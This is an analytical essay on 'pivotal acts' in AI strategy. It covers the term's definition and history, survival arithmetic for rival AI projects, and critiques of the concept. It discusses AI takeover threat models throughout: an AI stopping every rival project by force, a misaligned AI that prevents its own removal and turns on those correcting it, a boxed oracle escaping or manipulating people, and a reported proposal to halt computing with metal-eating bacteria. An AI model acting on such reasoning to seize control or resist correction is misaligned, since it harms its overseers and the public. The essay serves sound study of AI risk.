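# Pivotal acts in AI strategy: what counts as one, and whether stabilising acts can come before destructive ones

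## Why one safe AI might not be enough

In writing about the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that decisively secures a good long-run future for humanity or greatly raises the odds of one. Most proposals involve using a powerful AI to keep anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The idea is discussed mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and by people who argue with him. It comes from a worry that a developer could build a very powerful AI, make it entirely safe, and still leave the world in about as much danger as before.

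Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. An aligned AI can still have developers with terrible intentions. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

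In an essay on MIRI's website, first published in 2022 and since revised, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why a misaligned AI would be dangerous. First, intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. Second, developers lack good methods for making a smarter-than-human AI pursue the goal they want. Third, an AI with nearly any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering, so it can be lethal to humans without hating them.

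Many experts reject this picture. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. The second expects people to keep control, so that whoever builds superintelligence first dominates everyone else. The third expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without ending civilisation or giving any one actor control of the world. If the third camp is right, pivotal acts are unnecessary. The rest of the argument assumes that a misaligned AI could be fatal and that some developers might build one.

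On that assumption, there will be an acute risk period, a time during which some actor could build a world-destroying AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Making one safe AGI does not by itself end this period, because other actors could still build a dangerous one and nothing would reliably stop them.

### What happens after the first success

Suppose a company builds an AGI and aligns it perfectly. Its rivals could still build their own, since they have similar chips, have read many of the same papers, and now know that AGI can be built. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argues that others will catch up because the graphics processors used to train AI systems are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a project needs a smaller share of the world's computing power to reach the same level, so weaker actors can reach it too. Yudkowsky estimated that two years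 after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well.

He did not think restraint among the strongest players would fix this. If every big laboratory agreed to hold off, the deadline would move back, but it would remain unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Theft could bring the deadline forward. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived.

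This could end badly even if not every later builder is reckless. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Daniel Dewey (2015) considered the risk from "fast takeoff", a rapid climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Dewey argued that if each AI project carries some risk of causing a catastrophe this way, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

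Suppose each project has the same chance p of causing the catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n projects is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of 5% and twenty projects, the chance of survival is about 36%. Making the first project perfectly safe leaves nineteen risky ones and raises the chance to only about 38%. One careless project with a 50% risk would then halve that chance. The same reasoning can apply even in a world with a single project, because each use of a system can carry risk, as can each system built. Dewey (2014) warned in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses.

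The simple formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because the projects' risks are probably linked. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case no project is dangerous, or hard, in which case each project carries a 10% risk. The average risk per project is still 5%, but the chance of surviving twenty projects is now about 56%, because survival is certain if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the chance is only about 12%, and it keeps falling with each new project. The first success is only weak evidence that alignment is easy, raising the probability from 50% to about 53%.

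A more practical objection is that the first developer could give its safety methods away. That might be enough for builders who want to be careful, but Dewey doubted that many projects would be able or willing to make the investment that a robust solution requires. The methods also might not transfer to other designs. In a statement of its strategy, MIRI (2017) wrote that it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact without delays of several years. A rival with a different design would have to accept that delay voluntarily, even with a competitor close behind.

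Building a weaker AI doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could limit itself to what people in this debate call a passively safe system, one that lacks the ability to do great harm whatever it aims at. Yudkowsky replied in 2022 that a sponge is also passively safe, but owning one doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory (his stock example of the next builder) from destroying the world six months later. The same is true of a harmless AI, unless its owner can use it to stop the next project. Yudkowsky also claimed that no AI weak enough to be harmless could be used this way, which is a much stronger and more contested claim.

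### The first builders' window

In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, published in a series of transcripts, Yudkowsky said he expected a period of between three months and two years in which only a very few actors have AGI that can be scaled up to dangerously superhuman levels. So few actors could at least agree among themselves not to push their systems to the point of disaster. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if someone turned its intelligence up. This is explicitly a best case, in which "a lot of other social difficulties got resolved" beforehand.

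The range is one person's judgement, given without a calculation, so it is not very reliable as a forecast. It is still useful for showing how quickly the first developers might have to act. If it is anywhere near right, they must finish aligning their system, decide what to do with it and do it in less time than many government procurement programmes take. A window of twenty years would leave time for treaties, inspections and a good deal of trial and error on weaker systems.

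One argument is that the window could be much longer. Amadori and colleagues describe it as part of the view that the first actor to reach superintelligence will dominate. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Even if this is true, a growing lead doesn't remove the danger by itself, because a follower who falls further behind every month can still reach the level of ability where a misaligned system kills everyone. The lead does give the leader the means to stop that follower, if it chooses to use them.

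### Where the idea came from

The idea that a leader might use its advantage this way predates Yudkowsky's essay. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. All of these could solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races.

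Bostrom also wrote that a singleton might form if an agency with a decisive technological lead, for instance in AI, used it to prevent others from catching up. This is very nearly the logic of a pivotal act. He acknowledged that if a singleton went bad, there would be no neighbouring states to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, as there are when a single state goes bad.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is big enough, in technology and in other things, for its holder to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A holder could have this advantage without using it. Amadori and colleagues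 describe the use that matters here, which is to stop every other AI programme by force or the threat of it.

People disputed from the start whether any AI project could get that far ahead. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, drew a long argument in the comments. One participant suggested that the United States may have held a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still command only a modest fraction of the world's output. He agreed that a very fast jump in ability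 could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A third commenter objected that a project would only need to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, rather than out-produce all of it.

Dewey approached the matter from the other end, starting with the danger and asking what could end it. His 2014 slides list some early candidates: safety engineering that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, regulation that centralises or controls some kinds of AI research, and "radical" options such as extreme surveillance or a deliberate, controlled leap to a superintelligence with humane values. Drawing up and carrying out a complete solution, he thought then, was probably too hard. By the 2015 chapter he had settled on four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period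 of risk:

- International coordination, in which governments act together to restrain or take over dangerous development.
- Sovereign AI, meaning an AI that acts in the world on its own authority and itself prevents the catastrophe.
- An AI-empowered project, in which people stay in charge and use powerful AI as a tool to end the risk.
- Some other decisive technological advantage, from a technology besides AI.

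Dewey wanted any of these strategies to still work once governments got involved, since they might nationalise or restrict projects. He also wanted the strategies to account for the extra work of controlling a powerful AI, beyond building it. Only two of the four strategies require anyone to use a powerful AI.

MIRI's 2017 statement, published alongside a fundraising appeal, picked out the third entry as the most likely to succeed. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It said that almost nobody knows what such a future would look like, and warned that people who try to settle the question in a hurry are likely to make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity first needs a stable period in which to think, which can't begin until the acute risk period ends. In MIRI's view, ending the acute risk period takes some risk-mitigating technology, and the most likely way to get that technology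 soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

The earlier steps in the chain concern the developer. MIRI said the AGI should be "minimal", meaning fully aligned but no more capable than the job requires, since each extra ability makes alignment harder. Its builders need a thorough understanding of how the system solves problems, tight security, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead over competitors to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any project at the time met all its conditions. It described the chain as the most plausible explanation of a good outcome, if one occurs, but accepted that less likely paths also deserved some of the world's effort.

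This raises two questions. The first is what would count as removing the danger. A technology that delays the next builder by six months plainly doesn't end the acute risk period, and one that prevents dangerous projects for a century plausibly does, but many cases fall in between, and some ways of stopping every rival would themselves ruin the future they were meant to protect. The second is whether anyone could do it before the danger arrives. MIRI expected AGI to come before any other technology able to end the risk. If so, the first technology able to end the risk would be the same kind that creates it, and a great deal depends on whether an AI becomes able to prevent the catastrophe before some AI becomes able to cause it.

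## What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was drafting something like a textbook on AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now describes pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes most good deeds, since even ending a war can save millions of lives without changing whether humanity still exists in the distant future. Stopping a superintelligence from wiping everyone out would qualify because it changes everything that comes afterwards.

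Nobody can check on the world a billion years from now, so the entry also gives the more familiar definition, a good event that ensures a win or drastically raises the chance of one.

### Why the definition is guarded

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. A companion entry, *Guarded definition*, explains that people set aside a guarded term when they expect pressure to stretch a concept, and that they consider it unusually rude to stretch the term anyway. In the entry's example, a researcher called Alice wants an evolutionary biology programme to fund her study of supermarket shoppers. She argues that shopping is natural selection because people are natural objects and they select food. Her colleague Bob starts saying "ecologically natural selection" for things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that the new term covers supermarkets too, Bob has no way left to say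 what he means.

With AI, the pressure would come from money and from the appeal of easier work. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic cars. They can always link the topic to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to have an AI arms race. *Strained argument*, also on Arbital, compares such reasoning to stretching a hand across a cliff and not quite reaching the other side. In its example, someone watches a man hacksaw through a bicycle lock and suggests that he owns the bike, has lost the key, and might run from a camera because he has a phobia of being photographed.

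Some readers of Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, disliked being told how to use a term. One complained in the comments that nobody can make something rude just by declaring it so, and guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would need less guarding. The narrow meaning is still useful, but these readers have a point about the name, since "pivotal" and "act" are ordinary words that people think they already understand.

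### Applying it to cases

An act is pivotal if, largely by itself, it makes the world decisively better than it would otherwise have been. Acts that only add to something good that many other people are advancing anyway, such as economic growth or mathematical progress, don't qualify.

Arbital doesn't count curing cancer as a pivotal act, because the next AI project would go ahead just as before. Making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't count either, nor does a very expensive way of adding the equivalent of five IQ points that doesn't work reliably on people who are already very clever. Similarly, if all robotic cars malfunctioned at once and ran down pedestrians, many people would die and the disaster might influence later AI policy, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would carry on.

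The entry's short list of potential pivotal acts includes enhancing humans so that the best are significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced, and using a limited AI to prevent every hostile superintelligence, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It also includes uploading people to run their minds on computers at high speed, and building nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the other acts.

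A machine that only proves theorems is a harder case. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops the idea in a fictional, partly sketched conversation. Another Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and another Bob keeps finding ways for it to escape or manipulate people. Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then puts it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. Finally, she has it prove theorems that people chose beforehand, from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program checks each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and nobody reads the proof.

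Bob agrees that Alice's machine might be safe, and asks how it would save the world. Alice says it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob replies that it would advance some fields by decades, but MIRI's own research by perhaps a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up theorems to prove. If Alice lets the machine suggest theorems, it becomes more useful but regains a way to influence how people design later AIs.

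Bob's estimate of a week or month is a guess about one organisation's research, and a different approach to alignment might get much more out of a theorem prover. Arbital allows for this, saying that if somebody found a clever use for the machine that put humanity on a direct path to winning, MIRI would make it a high research priority. Whether the machine counts as pivotal therefore depends on what people can do with it, and impressive abilities alone are not enough.

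The sealed prover has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's sponge, and so do Arbital's examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part for AI design is finding a pivotal act that an AI could carry out without the abilities that would make it dangerous.

Arbital lists two cases as borderline without saying why. The first is a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies. If the monitoring caught every dangerous AI project for as long as necessary, such a government would seem to qualify easily. But a government can have strong powers on paper and still miss a project, or collapse after thirty years, so we can't tell from its existence alone whether the danger is over.

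The second is a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. Only about 9% of people score above that on the usual scale, so the change would be enormous. However, it would raise the bottom of the range and leave the top where it was, whereas Arbital's clear case of enhancement raises the top. Such a population might govern AI much better, but it would also contain many more people able to build dangerous AI.

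### The deck of cards

Arbital explains how an event can come first and still not matter much by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and every other card is a lesser AI, such as a chess program or a voice assistant. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or another card stops it for good.

In a well-shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red. Adding cards for a hundred chess programs makes the first ace come later but doesn't change the odds that it is red. Dealing 1% slower doesn't change those odds either, so a 1% slowdown of AI isn't pivotal. A joker that permanently kept aces from appearing would certainly matter a billion years later, though not necessarily for the better.

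A card that raised the red share from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the game continued, because the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to 10%. Arbital calls a rise from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Yet with about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. "Pivotal" is therefore a much higher standard than "important", and a person could reasonably spend a career on work that doesn't meet it.

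The two examples are far apart, and Arbital gives no cutoff between them, so it is unclear whether a rise from 50% to 75% would count. Two people can also agree on what an act would do but disagree about whether it is pivotal, because they start from different estimates. If someone thinks humanity already has a 90% chance of a good outcome, no act could raise it by more than ten points in their view.

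The comparison also leaves out that people could use extra time to learn to align AI. That would turn some black aces red, which dealing the cards more slowly never does. A delay of 1% probably wouldn't help much, but a delay of twenty years might.

### The change of meaning in 2021

For its first six years, the definition also covered catastrophes. A "pivotal" event was anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, so a misaligned AI taking over the universe and enhancing human intelligence both counted. On 16 November 2021, an editor changed the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then, "pivotal act" has referred only to the good events, "existential catastrophe" to the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both.

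The old usage made it unclear how hard a pivotal event is to bring about, because the term covered both destroying the world and saving it, and destroying it is probably much easier. In a text from before the change, the claim that an AI could cause a pivotal event may mean only that it could kill everyone. A reader who assumes the modern meaning would conclude that any AI strong enough to be dangerous is also strong enough to save the world, which people dispute.

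Yudkowsky and Ngo's September 2021 conversation came two months before the edit, so it is worth checking which meaning fits each passage of that kind. Dates aren't a perfect guide to the meaning, because the old usage survived. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter described a successful AI takeover as pivotal "in an even more destructive sense".

### Looser uses and two corrections

The term spread after MIRI published its 2021 conversations, and Raemon thinks most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. People now use the term in several looser senses.

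The most common definition of a pivotal act is shutting down all rival AI projects by force. Otto Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, describes the traditional proposal as burning all graphics processors (GPUs), and objects that it gives too little weight to people and power. The definition is too broad, because a developer who destroyed the chips once and then stopped would only delay rival projects until people made more. It is also too narrow, because it excludes enhancing human intelligence, which requires no attack on anyone.

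Others use the term for any act that frees a careful developer from the time pressure of competition. This is closer to Arbital's usage but still doesn't match it. Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers and running them 10,000 times faster as a pivotal act, even if every rival carries on at full speed. The researchers could do a century of work in under four days, and might still fail to solve alignment. Conversely, a developer with no rivals left could still rush for reasons of its own.

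Raemon's main correction is that "pivotal act" was never meant to cover things that delay AGI by a few years or decades, though people use it that way. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to use the time. If a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives six more years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, people must be able to extend the delay for as long as they need. When Raemon had raised the need for a second step in person, people tended to react as if it were new to them.

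Yudkowsky's own wording can wrongly suggest that a year's delay is enough for a pivotal act. A passage from his 2022 essay, quoted in Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is about stopping any other AGI "from destroying the world a year later". A year's delay with nothing to follow it would not meet the billion-year definition.

Johannes Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) corrects the separate mistake of treating "pivotal act" as another name for using AI to take over the world. Mayer defines it as any act, with or without AI, that gets humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish. Eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would count if it prevented misaligned AGI, and so would creating a global institution that regulated AI effectively.

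Mayer thinks that preventing every misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, but that the control needn't belong to one ruler. His example is an article so clear that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. When a commenter asked whether publishing it would count as a pivotal act, Mayer said yes, if its contents reached everyone who might build such an AI, now or later, and none of them wanted to build one on purpose. These are demanding assumptions, and they are needed because the act involves no enforcement.

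His standard is also stricter than Arbital's in one respect, because he wants an act that saves humanity with very high probability, whereas Arbital accepts one that drastically raises the odds. An act that raised the chance of survival from 10% to 60% would plausibly meet Arbital's standard but not his. Mayer adds that people can be wrong about whether a plan is pivotal, since this depends on what the plan would do. A commenter imagined an AI trying to take over, narrowly failing, and killing so many people that governments banned further development. Mayer put the chance of a lasting ban at probably less than 10%, because he thought governments might respond by racing to build their own AGI.

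The remaining disagreement is over the word "act". One of Mayer's readers disliked it because it suggests a single step, when people and AI systems might reduce the risk through many small ones. Mayer answered that if someone does X, then Y, then Z, we can call the whole series one action. This is logically fine, but if any series of steps by any number of people counts as one act, then every route to safety contains a pivotal act by definition, and the claim that humanity needs one is almost empty.

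Critch uses the term in the opposite way, for a single large act that is enough to put humanity on a safer path. He objects to one person, institution or AI bringing about the whole change of course, not to a big change itself. His alternative, a pivotal process, spreads the work over many institutions. This difference in usage often confuses arguments about pivotal acts, with one person defending any plan that would work and the other attacking a plan for one laboratory to act alone.

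### Whether the concept misleads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Raemon that people would think better about AI risk if they stopped using the term "pivotal act". He thought it divides the range of possible actions artificially and encourages people to look for heroic ones. He called it a "wrong-way reduction", a phrase from Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder, or even impossible, to solve. Planning for nanobots that destroy GPUs may be a worse problem than dealing with governments, companies and incentives, even though it feels clearer.

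Kulveit drew a comparison with nuclear power plants. Engineers make them safe by adding layers of protection at many points, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by bursting into the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the plant down safely, but nobody makes power plants safe this way. Kulveit accepted that heroic acts sometimes work, and claimed only that most safety comes from elsewhere. He suggested looking for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit or culture. For example, developers might want some parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better, though he didn't claim this would be enough.

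Kulveit also challenged people to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who defended the concept in the thread, thought this was a weak argument because AGI is new and its effects depend on how it works rather than on precedent. That seems right, since the absence of earlier examples would be good evidence only if earlier dangers had been similar.

Bensinger's main reply was that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action. Complex problems may rarely have dramatic solutions, but people can't use that general rule to recognise an exception. He also argued that the tidy version of the problem only looks harder, because a concrete plan makes the difficulties visible, while a vague one lets people stay hopeful without checking whether it could work.

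In the earlier illustration, twenty AI projects each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and humanity has about a 36% chance of getting through. If we add five independent safeguards, each of which stops half of the catastrophes that get past the others, the risk per project falls to about 0.16% and the chance of surviving all twenty rises to about 97%. No single safeguard accounts for this improvement, and the last one adds only three percentage points. Kulveit is therefore right that modest measures can together achieve what a pivotal act would.

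The same safeguards would fail if dangerous projects kept coming. Over a thousand projects, the chance of survival would be about 21%. The safeguards would also be less effective if they weren't independent, for example if an AI clever enough to get past one could usually get past the rest. Layered safeguards are enough only if they keep improving or something eventually limits the number of dangerous projects.

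Raemon reached a similar view. He granted that a safe outcome might not need a single all-or-nothing event, but pointed out that many plans sound helpful and never get humanity out of the acute risk period, even when combined. Kulveit rejected the idea that small changes generally don't add up, but agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan is supposed to reach. That question seems to be the part of the concept most worth keeping, and it applies to a treaty or a set of safeguards as much as to a single act. A defender of pivotal acts, replying to Critch, also accepted that people should choose a process if that is the plan most likely to succeed.

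The sharp line between pivotal and non-pivotal is harder to defend. Arbital itself treats the label as a substitute for calculation, and people wouldn't need it if they could reliably estimate how much each action helps. Kulveit warned that one sharp line tends to produce others, as when people divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform a pivotal act and weak ones that can't, and then divide safety tools by which of the two they work on.

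What counts as a pivotal act matters for whether AI will be able to save the world before it can destroy it. These two abilities are hard to place on a single scale, because an AI could be far better at designing molecules than at persuading governments, and the level of ability an act requires depends on how much people help and who resists. Comparing a particular act with a particular danger avoids some of this difficulty, because it can take into account the different skills each may require.

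## What makes an act stabilising and what makes it destructive

A stabilising act is a pivotal act that ends the chance that anyone builds a world-destroying AI, or greatly reduces it for a long time. A destructive act is an action by an AI, or by people using one, that causes an existential catastrophe. The two might be impossible to tell apart in the first few days, because either could begin with a powerful AI breaking into laboratories and disabling computers around the world. They differ in who they stop, for how long, and what state they leave everyone else in.

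### What a stabilising act must achieve

A stabilising act has to reach every project able to build a dangerous AI, including secret ones and ones that start later, and it has to last until the danger is over. It also has to leave civilisation in good enough shape to use the time gained, and to end in something better than the same race starting again.

The first two conditions follow from the definition, and the last two depend on what the stable period is for. People struggling to find food could not do the work that MIRI's 2017 account describes for that period, which is to develop better judgement and reasoning and to work out how to align AGI that acts entirely on its own.

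An act can be pivotal without being stabilising. Uploading fifty researchers, as in Arbital's example, would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The danger would continue until the researchers acted on what they had learned, so uploading them would be at most the first part of a stabilising act.

A longer delay isn't always better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, most of whom would die of other causes during a very long delay. In his models, it is often worth accepting even a high chance of catastrophe, and for many parameter settings the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Someone who cares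 just as much about future generations would accept a far longer wait, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose k builders are working on advanced AI, and each has a chance h of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others. To survive T years, humanity has to avoid a catastrophe kT times, once per builder per year, so the chance of survival is (1 − h)ᵏᵀ. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

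| Situation | Builders | Yearly risk per builder | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| One builder, no more careful than before | 1 | 10% | 35% |
| All five builders become careful | 5 | 2% | 36% |
| One careful builder | 1 | 2% | 82% |
| One careful builder, plus a careless one that the act missed | 2 | 2% and 10% | 28% |

In the first case, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within about sixteen months. If everyone slowed down by 1%, the builders would do 9.9 years of work in ten years, and humanity's chance of surviving those ten years would rise only from 0.52% to 0.54%.

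Reducing the number of builders helps about as much here as making them more careful, and neither is enough alone. The act also has to reach everyone. In the last row, one careless builder that escapes notice lowers the chance of survival from 82% to 28%, even though the act stopped all the others.

The careful builder's monopoly gives only a few decades in which somebody has to bring the yearly risk close to zero. If the risk stays at 2% a year, the chance of survival falls to 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred.

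By the same formula, a pause that changes neither k nor h only postpones the loss. Suppose all five builders stop for five years, learn nothing, and then carry on as before. Ten years from the start, the chance that humanity is still there is about 7%, compared with 0.5% without the pause, because the builders have done only five years of dangerous work. After fifteen years they have done ten, and the chance falls to 0.5%. The pause does give everyone five more years of life, which is worth having.

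A pause could even make things worse. If five more builders used it to catch up, the chance of surviving ten years of renewed racing would be about one in 38,000. If the number of builders stayed at five and people used the pause to halve the yearly risk, the chance would be nearly 8%. To match the single careful builder's 82%, all five would have to get their risk down to about 0.4% a year. This may be possible if people can solve alignment once and then share the solution, but it would be very hard to do in a short pause.

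"Slowing down AI" can therefore mean things with very different effects. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes both a general slowdown in progress, for instance because funding declines, and a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work. A general slowdown mostly makes progress take longer, whereas shifting resources away from riskier work lowers h.

The yearly risk won't stay constant. It probably rises as systems become more capable and falls as people learn to control them, so a delay just before the most dangerous stage is worth more than one long before it. The formula also leaves out the risk of the act itself. On these numbers, someone who believed the 0.5% figure should accept an act with a 99% chance of killing everyone if success led to the 82% world, while someone who thought humanity already had a 60% chance should refuse the same act if its risk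 of catastrophe were above about 27%. A high enough estimate of the background danger can thus justify almost any gamble, and people know less about that number than about any of the others.

### A misaligned AI carries out the act

An attempt at a stabilising act can turn destructive if the AI carrying it out is misaligned. Stopping every AI developer for decades may require a system that can find people who hide, overcome resistance, and prevent its own removal. If its aims are wrong, it can use these abilities against the people trying to correct it. This matters most if an AI must be capable of killing everyone before it can protect people.

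As a precaution, MIRI proposed building a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned system with its abilities kept to a minimum. Several readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was advising developers to do a little safety work and deploy at once. Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that developers should also over-engineer the system for safety, and that a good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out to be much smarter than they intended.

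One commenter asked whether developers could run a system with a known, unsolved safety problem if they kept it too small for the problem to appear. The reply was that a team that had to rely heavily on this with its first AGI would probably be in serious trouble. A system that never searches for harmful solutions would be better than one that searches for them and fails because it lacks the hardware, because a hardware limit protects people only if nobody has misjudged what the system can do with it.

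### The act halts AI by wrecking civilisation

Anything that destroys enough of modern industry will stop AI development for a while. In September 2024, a LessWrong user described an extreme version, spreading bacteria that break down the materials in computer hardware. The user was looking for a flaw in one of Yudkowsky's arguments and did not advocate the plan. They had no background in microbiology and said the plan would probably kill a lot of people.

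Yudkowsky holds that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous even if misaligned. His usual example of a strong enough act is burning all GPUs, which he thinks would take a dangerously capable AI. A LessWrong user replied that the act needn't involve an AI, and that it could destroy many other things along with the GPUs, as long as some people survived. The user's example of survivors was isolated peoples in the Amazon, who live without forged metal and would be barely affected.

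Most objections were about biology. Known microbes damage metal slowly and in particular conditions, and commenters thought it was far beyond anyone's ability to make one that could attack every alloy, everywhere, even through paint. Computer makers could also switch to materials that the microbe didn't attack. A microbe that consumed every metal could kill everyone, since living things need several metals.

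Another commenter argued that the proposal's cleverness didn't matter, because it works by collapsing industrial society without killing everyone, and dropping a large enough rock on the Earth would do the same. Someone else thought that Yudkowsky never meant his idea of a weak act to include the collapse of civilisation, because there are several obvious ways to cause it. The reply was that the obvious ways are either local and temporary or too big for a small group to carry out.

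This last exchange is partly about the word "weak". The LessWrong user applied it to acts that didn't threaten to wipe out humanity, whereas Yudkowsky's argument applies it to the AI. The user is right that the argument, as Yudkowsky put it, doesn't cover an act that uses no AI. But even if the biology worked, the proposal would fail as a stabilising act. The survivors would have no computers on which to study alignment, and most of the people who understood the problem would probably be dead. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry, they would face the same race and might have forgotten why anyone had feared it. If they never rebuilt it, humanity's prospects would be permanently ruined, which is by definition an existential catastrophe.

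Less extreme versions raise the same difficulty. In a LessWrong discussion about destroying the world's chip factories with nuclear weapons, one person doubted that a ten-year delay would leave the world any better placed. Another replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, the delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. This reply holds only if researchers can keep working after a nuclear attack on several countries, because the time they can spend on alignment matters more than the length of the delay.

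### The holders keep the power

An act can also succeed technically but leave the world in the hands of people who misuse their power. A developer who can reliably aim an AI at everyone's flourishing can use the same method to aim it at anything else. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* concludes that if people solve the technical problem, some person or group will eventually make a decision about the future of the universe. A permanent dictatorship would fully meet the first two conditions for a stabilising act, since a dictator has every reason to stop all rival AI projects for ever.

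Bensinger's explanation of what MIRI meant by a trustworthy project is partly meant to guard against this. Everyone in the chain of command should understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and non-technical managers shouldn't be able to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. The project should care about people alive today as well as the distant future, and should have enough moral humility not to rush ahead with every idea that sounds good.

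These are sensible requirements, but they concern people's character and knowledge, and power may change both. The requirement about managers also relies heavily on trusting the technical leaders, because it protects much less against an engineer who wants to rule the world than against an executive who wants to launch an unsafe system.

Well-meaning holders can also do lasting harm by locking in a mistaken idea of the good. That is why MIRI wanted the period of risk to end before anyone made irreversible decisions about the long-run future. It hoped that nobody would need to hurry once outside competition had stopped.

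### Time pressure without rivals

Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, argues that the people who control the AI might still have reasons to hurry after competing projects are shut down. He makes his scenario as favourable to a pivotal act as he can, then shows how a deadline could arise anyway.

In his story, a group of people have been enhancing their own intelligence, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They eventually build a limited AI that uploads them, gives them unlimited time to work, and permanently removes the threat from every competing project. It also keeps them sane and rational, and guarantees that any AI they build later will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, which acts on its own authority. A majority can also take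 away a member's vote, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

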